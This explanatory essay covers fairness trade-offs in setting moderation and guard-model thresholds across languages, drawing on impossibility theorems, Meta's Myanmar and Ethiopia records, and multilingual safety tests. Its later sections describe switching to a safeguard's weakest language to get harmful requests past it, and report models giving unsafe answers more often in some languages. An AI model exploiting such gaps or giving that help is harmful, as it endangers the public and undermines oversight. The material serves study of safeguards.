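# Fairness criteria for setting safety thresholds across languages and dialects

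## What a safety threshold does, and who bears each kind of error

A safety threshold is the score at or above which an automated safeguard acts on a piece of text. Social media companies use safeguards to find hate speech, threats and scams in users' posts. AI companies use them to keep people from getting a chatbot's help with, for example, a biological weapon. Some safeguards are moderation classifiers, which score text for one or more kinds of harm. Others are guard models, language models trained to judge whether a prompt or reply is unsafe. A chatbot's refusals also serve as a safeguard, but they have no visible score.

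The share of harmful text that a single threshold catches can differ considerably between language varieties, and so can the share of harmless text that it wrongly flags. (A variety here means a language, a dialect, or a way of writing one, such as Hindi in Latin script.) A company that wants to treat speakers of different varieties fairly therefore has to decide what to equalize, and the options conflict. Much of the theory comes from work on loans and bail, where errors affect a different set of people than they do in moderation.

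### From a message to a consequence

Suppose someone posts in Swahili on a small social app that screens posts with OpenAI's moderation model. The app's owner is the operator, the company that deploys a safeguard in a product. OpenAI is the provider, the company that built the safeguard. As OpenAI's developer guide describes, the app sends the text to the model, which returns a yes-or-no flag and thirteen scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm (hate, threatening harassment, instructions for self-harm and so on). The operator can act on the flag or compare the scores with its own thresholds. Either way, the operator chooses the consequence, such as hiding the post, queuing it for a human reviewer or taking action against the account. OpenAI keeps upgrading the model, so policies built on particular scores "may need recalibration over time", according to the guide.

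Large platforms both make the prediction and decide how to act on it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Meta's systems also factor in the severity of the possible violation and how widely the post is spreading, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), a paper by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. A removal can count against the account, and automation works so fast that violations can accumulate until Meta disables the account. In the Board's Al-Shifa Hospital case, about footage of a strike in Gaza, Meta removed the post and rejected the user's appeal based solely on a classifier score, without human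 review.

With chatbots, the consequence may just be a worse answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a biology question to the Claude Fable 5 model, the system passes the question to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, at which point the old message can set off the classifier again. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no substitute answer.

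A flag can also have no effect that the user notices. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage design in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes whatever it flags to a more accurate one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without causing refusals directly, because its flags only lead to a second check. An auditor would therefore learn little about what users experience from its error rate alone.

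### Counting the errors

The standard measures are easiest to understand with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive in one language, 100 of them harmful, and the safeguard gives each message one of four possible scores.

| Score | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 153 | 170 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 693 | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

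With the threshold at 0.4, the safeguard flags the messages in the top two rows. It catches 76 of the 100 harmful messages, so its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches, is 76%, and its miss rate is 24%. It also flags 54 of the 900 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of 6%. This rate matters to innocent speakers because it is the chance that a harmless message gets flagged. Recall and the false-positive rate together make up the operating point. Of the 130 flagged messages, 76 are harmful, so precision, the share of harmful messages that a reviewer finds in the queue, is 58%.

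Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, which is 10% here. If harm were ten times rarer at the same operating point, 100 of 10,000 messages would be harmful. The safeguard would catch 76 of them but also flag 594 harmless messages, so precision would drop to 11%. Two languages can therefore have identical recall and false-positive rates even though most flags are right in one and wrong in the other.

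Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. At 0.8, only 12 harmless messages (1.3%) are flagged, but recall falls to 48%. At 0.1, recall rises to 93%, but so does the false-positive rate, to 23%. Meta made this kind of trade in its initial response to the Israel-Gaza conflict in 2023, when it temporarily lowered the confidence thresholds of several classifiers for content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. The Oversight Board found that this made Meta less likely to leave violating posts up but also led to "drastic removal of non-violating content". *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, calls systematic wrongful flags over-moderation and systematic misses under-moderation.

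Two other properties, calibration and ranking quality, depend on the scores but not on the threshold. The scores in the table are calibrated, meaning that 80% of messages scored 0.8 are harmful, 40% of those scored 0.4 are harmful, and so on. Ranking quality is how well the scores place harmful messages above harmless ones. It is usually measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly picked harmful message scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; the scores in the table have an AUC of 0.92.

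A threshold also implies a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful flag. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), an account of fairness work at Facebook, derives the relationship. If a miss does *c* times as much damage as a wrongful flag, and a message has probability *p* of being harmful, the expected damage is 1 − *p* from flagging it and *cp* from letting it through. Flagging is therefore the less damaging choice on average once *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). In the paper's medical example, an untreated cancer is four times as bad as needless chemotherapy, so the doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 20%. In its spam example, a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a miss, so the cut-off is 0.91. The formula can also be used to work out the ratio that a given threshold implies. A safeguard that flags at 0.4 in the table suits someone who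 thinks a miss is one and a half times as bad as a wrongful flag, and one that flags at 0.1 suits someone who thinks it is nine times as bad.

All of this assumes calibrated scores. Bakalar and colleagues distinguish the decision threshold, which is the number in the settings, from the implied threshold, which is the actual probability of harm at that number. The two can match in one language and differ in another.

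### Why the same threshold behaves differently by language

Suppose the safeguard scores the same 1,000 messages in a second language, and every score is half as high. The messages keep the same order, so the AUC is still 0.92. But the messages that scored 0.4 now score 0.2, below the threshold, and recall drops from 76% to 48%. The false-positive rate also falls, from 6% to 1.3%, so anyone who looked only at wrongful flags would conclude that the safeguard treated speakers of the second language better. A threshold of 0.2 for that language would restore the original recall and false-positive rate. If the scores instead mixed harmful and harmless messages together, no threshold could restore both.

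Both faults occur in practice. In *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues tested Perspective, a widely used toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, on German tweets about Covid vaccines. The median score was 0.132 for the German originals and 0.012 for their machine translations into English. About four times as many tweets would have faced moderation in German as in English. The gap is probably not mainly due to translation softening insults, because the scores of Italian tweets hardly changed when they were translated the same way. The scores date from 2022 and 2023, and the service may have changed since.

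*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reads a Perspective score of 0.8 as roughly 80% of users judging the text toxic, while Nogara and colleagues hold that the score has no absolute meaning. The German result makes the first reading hard to maintain for both German and English, unless German readers really are that much quicker to take offence. A similar problem appears outside toxicity scoring. In tests of general-purpose models on ordinary decision tasks, *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) found that the cut-off needed to hold errors to 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Outside English, the models' accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average but their confidence fell by only 1.8, so they grew overconfident.

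Unequal training data causes much of this. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 people who build language tools or harm detectors, mostly for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. These languages are low-resource, meaning they have little text or labelled data for training and testing, though three of the four have around 80 million speakers or more. The interviewees thought more data would only partly help, because the standard tools for splitting text into pieces suit English, and these languages can build thousands of words from a single root. One such tool reduces a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, to the stem for "sprout", so detectors miss the harassment.

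Developers often fill the gap with machine translation, which introduces its own faults. Kenyan researchers told Shahid and colleagues that Google Translate favours an outdated form of Sheng, a mix of Swahili and English. If a developer translates the harmful examples but leaves the harmless ones in English, a model can also learn to treat an unfamiliar script as a sign of danger. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open guard model, identifies this false association as a risk of multilingual training, and the model's developers included both safe and unsafe examples in each of their 46 languages.

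Some harmful messages contain no slurs, profanity or explicit threats. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of a message asking a child not to tell their mother about a chat, which may be grooming if a stranger sent it but may be about a surprise present if an older sibling did. Coded speech can also avoid such words. Meta's systems missed a Polish post that urged transgender people towards suicide through a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag and a phrase about curtains that hang themselves. One of Shahid's interviewees said that people in Kenya spread hatred in the 2007–08 election with the Swahili word for "spots" and by 2022 had switched to a line from a popular song. A classifier trained mostly on English has few examples from which to learn these meanings.

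Official language coverage is a weak guarantee for the same reasons. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) puts the reach of its newer systems at the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before. But when Sabadin and colleagues ran PolyGuard, an open guard model, on hate without marked words and on harmless look-alikes, its AUC was 0.87 in English and close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, both of which are among its training languages. (They work for or advise a company that sells harm detection, though the systems they tested are other people's.)

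### Who bears each error

A false positive first harms the speaker, who loses a post, an answer or an account, but it also harms readers. Instagram's nudity classifier failed to detect the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese across the top of an image in a Brazilian post showing symptoms of the disease. It removed the post, and women who might have learned from it could no longer see it.

A miss harms someone other than the sender. With abuse, threats and scams, that person is the target, who usually has to understand the message for it to work and so often shares the sender's language. Both kinds of error can therefore affect different members of the same community. Sabadin and colleagues call these people the silenced and the unprotected, and point out that helping one group can hurt the other. Lowering the sensitivity to spare speakers of a dialect also reduces their protection from abuse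 in that dialect. The two errors don't always affect the same community, since abuse in a majority language often targets people who speak another language at home.

Harm from weapons and cyberattacks isn't limited to speakers of the language in which someone asked for help. Someone who gets help with a pathogen by asking in Swahili may harm people who don't speak it. Anthropic gave the scale of that harm as its reason for launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely benign. People asking about their lab results had their questions blocked for a protection that everyone shared. An update in August 2026 cut the biology diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's testing.

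In moderation, leniency towards speakers comes at the expense of targets and bystanders, who have fairness claims of their own. The cases that shaped the fairness literature look different. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) used American credit scores and proposed that, of the people who would repay a loan, the same fraction in each racial group should qualify for one. The main fairness claim there belongs to the person being scored, and leniency mostly costs the lender money. In the paper's example, the rule kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, compared with 99.3% for a single threshold that ignored race. Bail is closer to moderation, because a defendant whom a judge releases may hurt someone, but the fairness debate has still centred on defendants who are scored wrongly. Medicine is simpler than either because, as Bakalar and colleagues note, both kinds of error can fall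 on the same patient.

People who agree on all these facts still disagree about what to equalise, and when base rates differ, it is mathematically impossible for any realistic safeguard to satisfy them all. Advocates of equal recall want a safeguard to catch the same share of harmful text in every language variety, so that nobody is easier to attack because of the language they speak. Advocates of equal false-positive rates want harmless messages to have the same chance of being wrongly flagged in every variety. Advocates of equal user burden also consider how much each wrongful flag burdens the user, so that innocent users everywhere can expect the same total burden. A fourth group accepts whatever error rates result and wants a score to mean the same in every language, so that 0.8 stands for an 80% chance of harm in both Tamil and English.

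## Why recall, false-positive rates and calibration cannot all be equal

A company cannot treat every language equally on every measure if harm is more common in some languages than in others, or if its safeguard is better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones in some languages than in others. The conflict created by unequal base rates of harm became well known in 2016 through an argument about risk scores in American courts, and a few lines of algebra can prove it.

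### How the base rate ties the measures together

Suppose *N* messages arrive in a language and a share *p* of them is harmful. The safeguard catches recall × *pN* harmful messages and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* harmless ones, where FPR is the false-positive rate. With PPV (positive predictive value) standing for precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one. Writing that ratio both ways gives

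[FPR × (1 − *p*)] / [recall × *p*] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × recall.

Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows that if a safeguard has the same recall and precision in two languages, its false-positive rates must be in proportion to *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds that a message in each language is harmful. If those odds differ, then recall, precision or the false-positive rate must differ too. This holds however the safeguard works, whether it is a keyword list, a guard model or a team of human moderators.

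Suppose a safeguard has a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 1% in two languages. Its precision is 43% in the language with a base rate of 1%, but only 7% in the one with a base rate of 0.1%. To reach 43% in the second language at the same recall, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate there to about 0.1%. Raising the threshold would do that, but it would also lower recall.

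In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) illustrate the trade-off with invented parole figures. Their predictor has the same error rates for men and women, but men fail on parole more often, so its predictions of success are less reliable for men. Tuning the predictor to make these predictions equally reliable lowers the miss rate for men from 40% to 20%, while the rate for women stays at 40%.

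Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool labelled Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk label was right equally often for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and recall are equal for both groups, the identity requires a false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

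Base rates can differ much more, in relative terms, in online speech. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022. The annotators judged 1.0% of German tweets and 0.3% of Indonesian tweets hateful. The share was 1.7% for users in India and 0.2% for users in Kenya. If a detector had 75% recall and a 1% false-positive rate in both countries, 56% of its flags would be correct in India and 13% in Kenya. If a platform required equal recall and precision instead, the false-positive rate in India would be more than eight times Kenya's.

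Base rates also depend on what a policy counts as harm. *HateDay* counted attacks on political groups. These made up 66% of the German hate, so leaving them out would cut the German rate to about 0.3%. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, applied Twitter's hateful-conduct policy to 540,000 tweets from the same day and found an average hate rate of 0.29% across eight languages. A company can therefore widen or narrow the conflict between fairness criteria by how it words its rules, probably without noticing.

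### Calibrated scores meet the same limit

Calibration is a different requirement from equal precision, as Chouldechova points out. Suppose a safeguard flags every message that scores above 0.5. If the flagged messages all score 0.9 in one language and 0.6 in another, precision is 90% in the first and 60% in the second, even though the scores are calibrated in both. So the identity doesn't by itself rule out calibrated scores with equal error rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) rules out that combination with a separate theorem.

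"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" proves that no scoring method can meet three conditions at once unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Applied to moderation, the conditions are that scores are calibrated within each language, that harmless messages have the same average score in both languages, and that harmful messages have the same average score in both. The two averages generalise the error rates to scores that have no threshold yet.

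The proof begins with the fact that calibrated scores add up to the number of harmful messages. The scores of the 1,000 messages in the previous section's table, for example, add up to 100, which is how many of them are harmful. Now call the average score of harmless messages *x* and the average score of harmful messages *y*. Dividing the total by the number of messages gives

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*).

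In the table, the average score is 0.51 for harmful messages (*y*) and 0.054 for harmless ones (*x*). In a language where only 1% of messages are harmful, a calibrated safeguard with the same *y* would have an *x* of 0.005. A calibrated safeguard can have the same two averages in languages with different base rates only if every harmless message scores 0 and every harmful one scores 1.

When base rates are equal, a safeguard can satisfy all three conditions by giving every message the same score, equal to the base rate, but it would then be useless. A more informative score that satisfies them may or may not exist. Unless the most accurate calibrated score already meets the conditions, the company has to give up some accuracy to meet them.

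Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a detector can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This approximate result barely constrains detectors of rare harms, because it uses the difference between base rates, and 1.0% and 0.3% are almost the same when subtracted. The exact equations compare odds, which differ by a factor of more than three. Suppose the base rates are 1.0% in German and 0.3% in Indonesian, and a detector has 75% recall and 43% precision in both. Its false-positive rates must then be 1% and 0.3%, respectively. People may disagree about whether this gap matters, because it is only 0.7 percentage points but means that innocent German speakers are more than three times as likely to be flagged.

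Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that the conflict remains even if calibration is weakened to require only that a score mean the same thing in both groups. A score of 0.8 could then stand for a 60% chance of harm, as long as it did so in both. Their main result is broader, showing that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair, even when base rates are equal, because if the groups' data differ, the model can satisfy every criterion on the list and still violate another.

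That result is true for languages but rather weak, because Tamil and English text differ in many ways and the criterion that fails might compare something as unimportant as average word length. The result still gives a company a reason not to present a passed checklist as proof of fairness.

### How much equality calibration leaves room for

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a company that keeps its scores calibrated can sometimes also equalise one of these across languages and dialects: the average score of harmless items, the average score of harmful items, or one weighted sum of the two kinds of error. When base rates differ, it can't equalise two of them at once without perfect prediction.

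The method withholds information about some messages from the group that the model serves better. Suppose harmful messages have an average score of 0.5 in one language and 0.3 in another, and the base rate in the better-served language is 1%. The company picks 41% of that language's messages at random and gives each a score of 0.01, whatever it contains. The average score of harmful messages in that language falls to 0.3. The scores stay calibrated because about 1% of the randomly picked messages are harmful, but a death threat among them now has the same score as a birthday greeting. Pleiss and colleagues find this solution troubling, but they prove that no other method achieves the match with fewer errors, assuming that the company can't improve the scores of the worse-served group.

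Matching one measure of error between groups had different results on three datasets. In income predictions, matching men's and women's average scores among high earners widened the gap in average scores among lower earners. Heart disease predictions for middle-aged and older patients needed little change, because the weighted sum of errors was already about equal for the two groups. On the COMPAS data, matching false-positive rates was impossible because it would have required scores for white defendants that were less informative than giving them all the same score.

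Rare harm makes that kind of failure more likely, as the *HateDay* figures show. Suppose German and Indonesian scores are both calibrated, with base rates of 1.0% and 0.3%, and the company wants harmless tweets to have the same average score in both languages. The Indonesian average can't exceed 0.003, which it reaches when every tweet's score equals the base rate. By the equation above, the German average can be that low only if hateful German tweets score at least 0.70 on average. The best German detector in *HateDay* had an average precision (precision averaged over the levels of recall) of 19%. If its scores were calibrated, hateful tweets could average no more than about 0.19. So with those detectors, calibration rules out equal average scores even for harmless tweets alone.

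### When the safeguard ranks messages less well in one language

Equal base rates wouldn't solve the problem if the safeguard were worse at separating harmful from harmless messages in one language. Suppose that 1% of messages are harmful in both Language A and Language B. The safeguard gives each message a raw score, which isn't yet a probability. Harmful and harmless scores each follow a bell curve, and all the curves have the same width. The centres of the two curves are 3 standard deviations apart in Language A, which gives an AUC of 0.98, and 2 apart in Language B, which gives an AUC of 0.92.

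Half of the harmful messages in Language B fall in the top 2.8% of scores, which is not unusually bad. In their 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues used the best supervised detector for each language and found about half of hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. They also found that no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language.

The company runs Language A at a false-positive rate of 1%, which gives a recall of 75%. It has several ways to make Language B "equal". The counts below are for 100,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and are rounded to the nearest ten.

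| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 75% | 1.0% | 43% | 750 | 990 |
| B with equal false-positive rate | 37% | 1.0% | 27% | 370 | 990 |
| B with equal recall | 75% | 9.2% | 8% | 750 | 9,140 |
| B with equal precision | 23% | 0.3% | 43% | 230 | 300 |
| B with the same calibrated cut-off | 41% | 1.3% | 25% | 410 | 1,240 |

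In Language A, the threshold sits 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless scores, because 1% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. This is 0.67 standard deviations below the centre of the harmful scores, so three-quarters of harmful messages score above it.

**Equal false-positive rate.** The threshold stays 2.33 above the harmless centre, but the harmful centre is only 2 above it, so most harmful messages fall below the threshold and recall is half that in Language A. Innocent users have the same chance of a wrongful flag in both languages, but targets of abuse have much less protection in Language B.

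To equalise recall by catching 75% of harmful messages, the company has to lower the threshold to 1.33 above the harmless centre. More than nine times as many harmless messages then cross it, and about one in thirteen messages in the review queue would be harmful.

**Equal precision.** Because the base rate is 1% in both languages, equal precision requires the same ratio of recall to false-positive rate. That ratio is 75 to 1 in Language A, and Language B reaches it only when the threshold is 2.74 above the harmless centre. At that threshold, a flag is as likely to be correct as in Language A and very few innocent people are flagged, but the safeguard misses 77% of the harm.

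Suppose the company converts the raw scores into calibrated probabilities, and the threshold in Language A corresponds to an 11% chance of harm. If the company also flags at 11% in Language B, a score means the same thing in both languages, but Language B does worse on recall, false-positive rate and precision.

By the formula in the previous section, an 11% cut-off suits someone who thinks a miss is about eight times as bad as a wrongful flag. For that person, the calibrated cut-off minimizes total damage in Language B, but the damage is still twice as large as in Language A.

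### Equalized odds

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, by Hardt, Price and Srebro, introduced equalized odds, which requires all groups to have the same recall and the same false-positive rate. The standard way to visualize this requirement is the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. Each language has its own curve, and each threshold corresponds to a point on it. Equalized odds requires the two languages to be at the same point on the plot.

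Thresholds alone can't equalise both recall and false-positive rates for Languages A and B. Language A has higher recall at any given false-positive rate, so its curve lies above Language B's and meets it only at the two ends, where the safeguard flags nothing or flags everything. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) notes this for any pair of curves that don't otherwise touch. Real curves sometimes cross, and a company could then set both thresholds to land on the crossing. But that point may be a poor trade-off between misses and false positives, and with dozens of languages the curves are very unlikely to all cross at the same point.

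No threshold can raise Language B to Language A's curve, so the company can match both rates only by making the safeguard perform worse in Language A. Hardt, Price and Srebro do this by randomising the threshold. To match Language B's recall of 37% and false-positive rate of 1%, the company could lower the threshold in Language A until recall is 84% and the false-positive rate is 2.3%, then discard 56% of the flags at random. Both rates would then match, but for every 1,000 harmful messages in Language A, the safeguard would flag about 840 and discard nearly 470 of those flags, without making anyone in Language B safer.

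Under equalized odds, the worst-served group limits how well the system can perform for everyone. The argument for accepting this limit is that it gives the decision-maker a reason to collect better data on that group. This makes sense for a bank, which bears most of the cost of its own errors, but less for moderation, where discarding flags mainly harms the people whom the messages target. Whether it is ever right to make one group worse off for the sake of equality is a moral question that the mathematics does not settle.

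The company can equalise just one of the two error rates without randomising, by setting a separate threshold for each language. The table shows the trade-offs.

### Three causes of a gap

Suppose a company finds that its safeguard has lower recall in Indonesian than in German. The cause could be shifted scores, different base rates, or worse ranking. A new threshold fully fixes the problem only if the cause is shifted scores.

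**Shifted scores.** In the previous section's example, every score in one language was half as high as in the other. In Hardt, Price and Srebro's terms, such languages have matching ROC curves, because the same combinations of recall and false-positive rate are available in both, but at different thresholds. Perspective gives German tweets higher scores than their English translations, which could be a fault of this kind. A difference in medians can't establish that, though, because it doesn't show how well the tool ranks messages in either language.

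When base rates differ between two languages, the safeguard may still rank messages equally well in both. The company can then equalise recall and the false-positive rate, but precision will differ. If it instead flags messages at the same calibrated probability, the error rates will differ. For example, if harm in Language A were ten times rarer, at 0.1%, the 11% cut-off would give a recall of 46% instead of 75%, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% instead of 1%. The safeguard would rank messages just as well as before, but when harm is rarer, it takes stronger evidence to make a message 11% likely to be harmful. An auditor who saw only the drop in recall might mistake it for neglect of the language.

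If a model is worse at ranking harmful content above harmless content in one language, changing the threshold can't fix it. The company can choose whether speakers of that language face more missed harm or more false positives, but reducing one without increasing the other takes a better model, better data or more human review. In *HateDay*, the best detectors had a mean average precision of 23% in five European languages and 9% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Some of that gap may come from base rates, since average precision tends to fall as harm gets rarer. English scored only 10%, well below French at 38% and Spanish at 34%, so a lack of training data isn't the whole explanation either.

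Hate is harder to detect in some languages partly because people post more insults and swearing relative to hate, and detectors often mistake these for hate. Offensive tweets that weren't hateful outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and by 19 to 1 in Portuguese, so a Portuguese detector has far more offensive tweets to tell apart from hateful ones. Two equally good detectors could have different AUCs for that reason alone.

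The three causes often occur together, and a company needs labelled messages in each language to tell them apart. If the ROC curves coincide but the same threshold falls at different points on them, the scores have shifted. If one curve lies below the other, the ranking is worse in that language. Base rates don't appear on the curves, so the company must measure them on a random sample of real traffic.

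Most test sets can't be used to estimate the base rate of harmful content, because their designers decide how many harmful examples to include. The detectors in *HateDay* had a mean average precision of 87% on hand-built test cases, 40% on academic datasets and 9% on random tweets. However, random samples contain very little harm. At a base rate of 0.3%, the 20,000 Indonesian tweets that annotators labelled for *HateDay* include only about 60 hateful ones. If a detector caught 45 of those, its measured recall would be 75%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

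## The case for equal recall

Supporters argue for catching the same share of harmful text in every language for two reasons. One is fairness to the people harmful messages target. The other is security, because someone trying to get past a safeguard may be able to choose the language in which it works worst.

### Equal protection for targets

For the target of a threat, recall is the chance that the safeguard catches it. A woman in Addis Ababa doesn't choose the language in which her neighbours threaten her, and speaking English herself wouldn't help the classifier catch their threats. If a safeguard catches 75% of threats in English and 37% in Amharic, she has about half the protection of someone threatened in English, for a reason outside her control.

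Equal recall is mathematically the same rule that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed for loans. In lending, the rule helps the people the system scores, but in moderation it may disadvantage them.

Equal recall can still leave people exposed to different amounts of abuse. In the *HateDay* sample, 1.7% of tweets by users in India and 0.2% of tweets by users in Kenya were hateful. With 75% recall in both countries, about 43 hateful tweets in every 10,000 tweets would get through in India and 5 in Kenya. A supporter of equal recall can accept this, because they claim only that each harmful message should have the same chance of being caught. Someone who cares more about how much abuse people see would want higher recall in India. Recall also counts every harmful message equally, so a classifier could catch three-quarters of harmful messages in each of two languages while missing mostly insults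 in one and mostly death threats in the other.

### Myanmar and northern Ethiopia

People who make the equal-protection argument usually cite two conflicts as evidence. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned the consultancy BSR to study its effects in Myanmar, where it had about 20 million users. Meta's *Impact Assessment for Myanmar*, which summarizes the findings, reports that BSR concluded the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite offline violence.

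According to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), Facebook had 60 Myanmar-language experts reviewing content that summer and planned to have at least 100 by the end of the year. People BSR interviewed doubted that AI could handle Burmese, because there was so little data to train it on. Over 90% of phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a way of displaying Burmese that is incompatible with the international standard, Unicode. BSR expected a switch to Unicode to make it easier for users to report harmful posts and for Facebook to deal with hate speech.

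In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before any user reported it. That share rose to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and, according to Facebook (2018), to 63% of about 64,000 items in the third. These percentages leave out every post that nobody found, so they don't measure recall. Facebook would have reported the same 63% whether Myanmar's users had posted 64,000 hateful items or 640,000. BSR recommended that the company publish figures for Myanmar or for Burmese, including the prevalence of violating content, which would have let outsiders estimate how much Facebook missed.

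Most of the local people whom BSR consulted worried more about violence than about excessive removal. One explained that "our proximity to offline harm is much greater" than that of people abroad. BSR also ranked violence as the greater harm. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but it can't undo an injury, and hate speech was also driving activists and minorities to censor themselves. BSR therefore advised Facebook to set a lower bar for acting on misinformation that might lead to violence. This is good evidence of what people at risk wanted, but weaker evidence of what Burmese speakers in general wanted, because BSR deliberately focused on activists and vulnerable groups. Even some of them feared that more proactive removal would threaten free expression.

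Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) describes a more severe shortage during the war that began in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020. According to internal documents that a former employee leaked, Meta had no hate-speech classifier for Ethiopia in 2020, and its automated removal system couldn't read the local typeface. In 2021 Meta rated its own capacity to handle violent and inciting content there at zero out of three. A contractor employed about 25 moderators for a country of 117 million people, and they covered three of its 85 languages. One moderator told Amnesty International that they could wait months for an answer from Meta after noticing a new term of abuse for Tigrayans.

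On 9 and 10 October 2021, an anonymous Facebook page with more than 50,000 followers published the photograph, workplace and neighbourhood of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and accused him of helping to massacre people. His son reported the posts repeatedly. Attackers killed Amare outside his home on 3 November.

Meta disagreed with Amnesty's findings but said it couldn't comment further because of a lawsuit. It also told Amnesty that it could now review posts in Ethiopia's four most widely spoken languages and that in 2021 it had invested more in automated detection there.

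Both histories show how much harm can follow when a company neglects the languages of people in danger, but they don't isolate the effect of recall. Amare's son had already found the posts, so a better classifier would have helped only if Meta had acted on its flags more readily than on his reports. Amnesty also puts much of the blame on algorithms that spread inflammatory posts, and BSR warned against overestimating Facebook's part in abuses for which Myanmar's army and government were responsible.

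The histories also don't clearly support equal recall. In an article about both countries, Rohrbach calls for trained moderators in every language a platform's users speak. That is a demand for equal effort, which might still leave recall unequal. BSR recommended putting more resources into places with a higher risk of severe harm. On that view, Burmese speakers in 2018 may have been owed better protection than English speakers, who faced less danger.

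### How the weakest language affects security

The security argument doesn't depend on what anyone is owed. Researchers have repeatedly found that safeguards can weaken outside English. If people who want to misuse a system can choose their language, the system's protection in practice falls towards the lowest recall among the languages available to them.

Languages A and B from the previous section can illustrate this. At a false-positive rate of 1% in each, the safeguard catches 75% of harmful messages in A and 37% in B. If all misusers write in A, it catches 75% of what they send. If 40% of them switch to B, it catches

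0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 37% ≈ 60%.

Although most misusers still write in A, about 63% of the harmful messages that get through are now in B. If all misusers switch to B, effective recall is 37%, and improving the safeguard in A cannot raise it. A company that tests its safeguard only in A would still report 75% recall.

This argument applies more to harmful requests than to harmful posts, because someone asking a chatbot for help with a weapon can use any language, while a threat has to be in a language its target understands.

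### Is the weakest language a small one?

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested the common assumption that a safeguard's weakest language will be one with little training data. They tested 16 models with different settings for how random the answers are, for a total of 61 configurations. They gave each configuration 315 harmful prompts, ten times in each of ten languages, and had another model judge the 1.9 million answers. On a sample, two human evaluators agreed with that model's safe-or-unsafe judgments 93% and 97% of the time.

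English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Many configurations are near-copies of each other, so the count by model is more informative. Six of the 16 models did worst in English. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers in English were unsafe, compared with 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's GPT models fitted the usual expectation better and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

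Failure to understand the questions doesn't seem to explain why Grok appeared safer in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked its answers in English and three low-resource languages and found signs of incomprehension in about 2%. Removing those answers changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. A model's weakest language can also depend on the test. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, but that group had eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations than the first.

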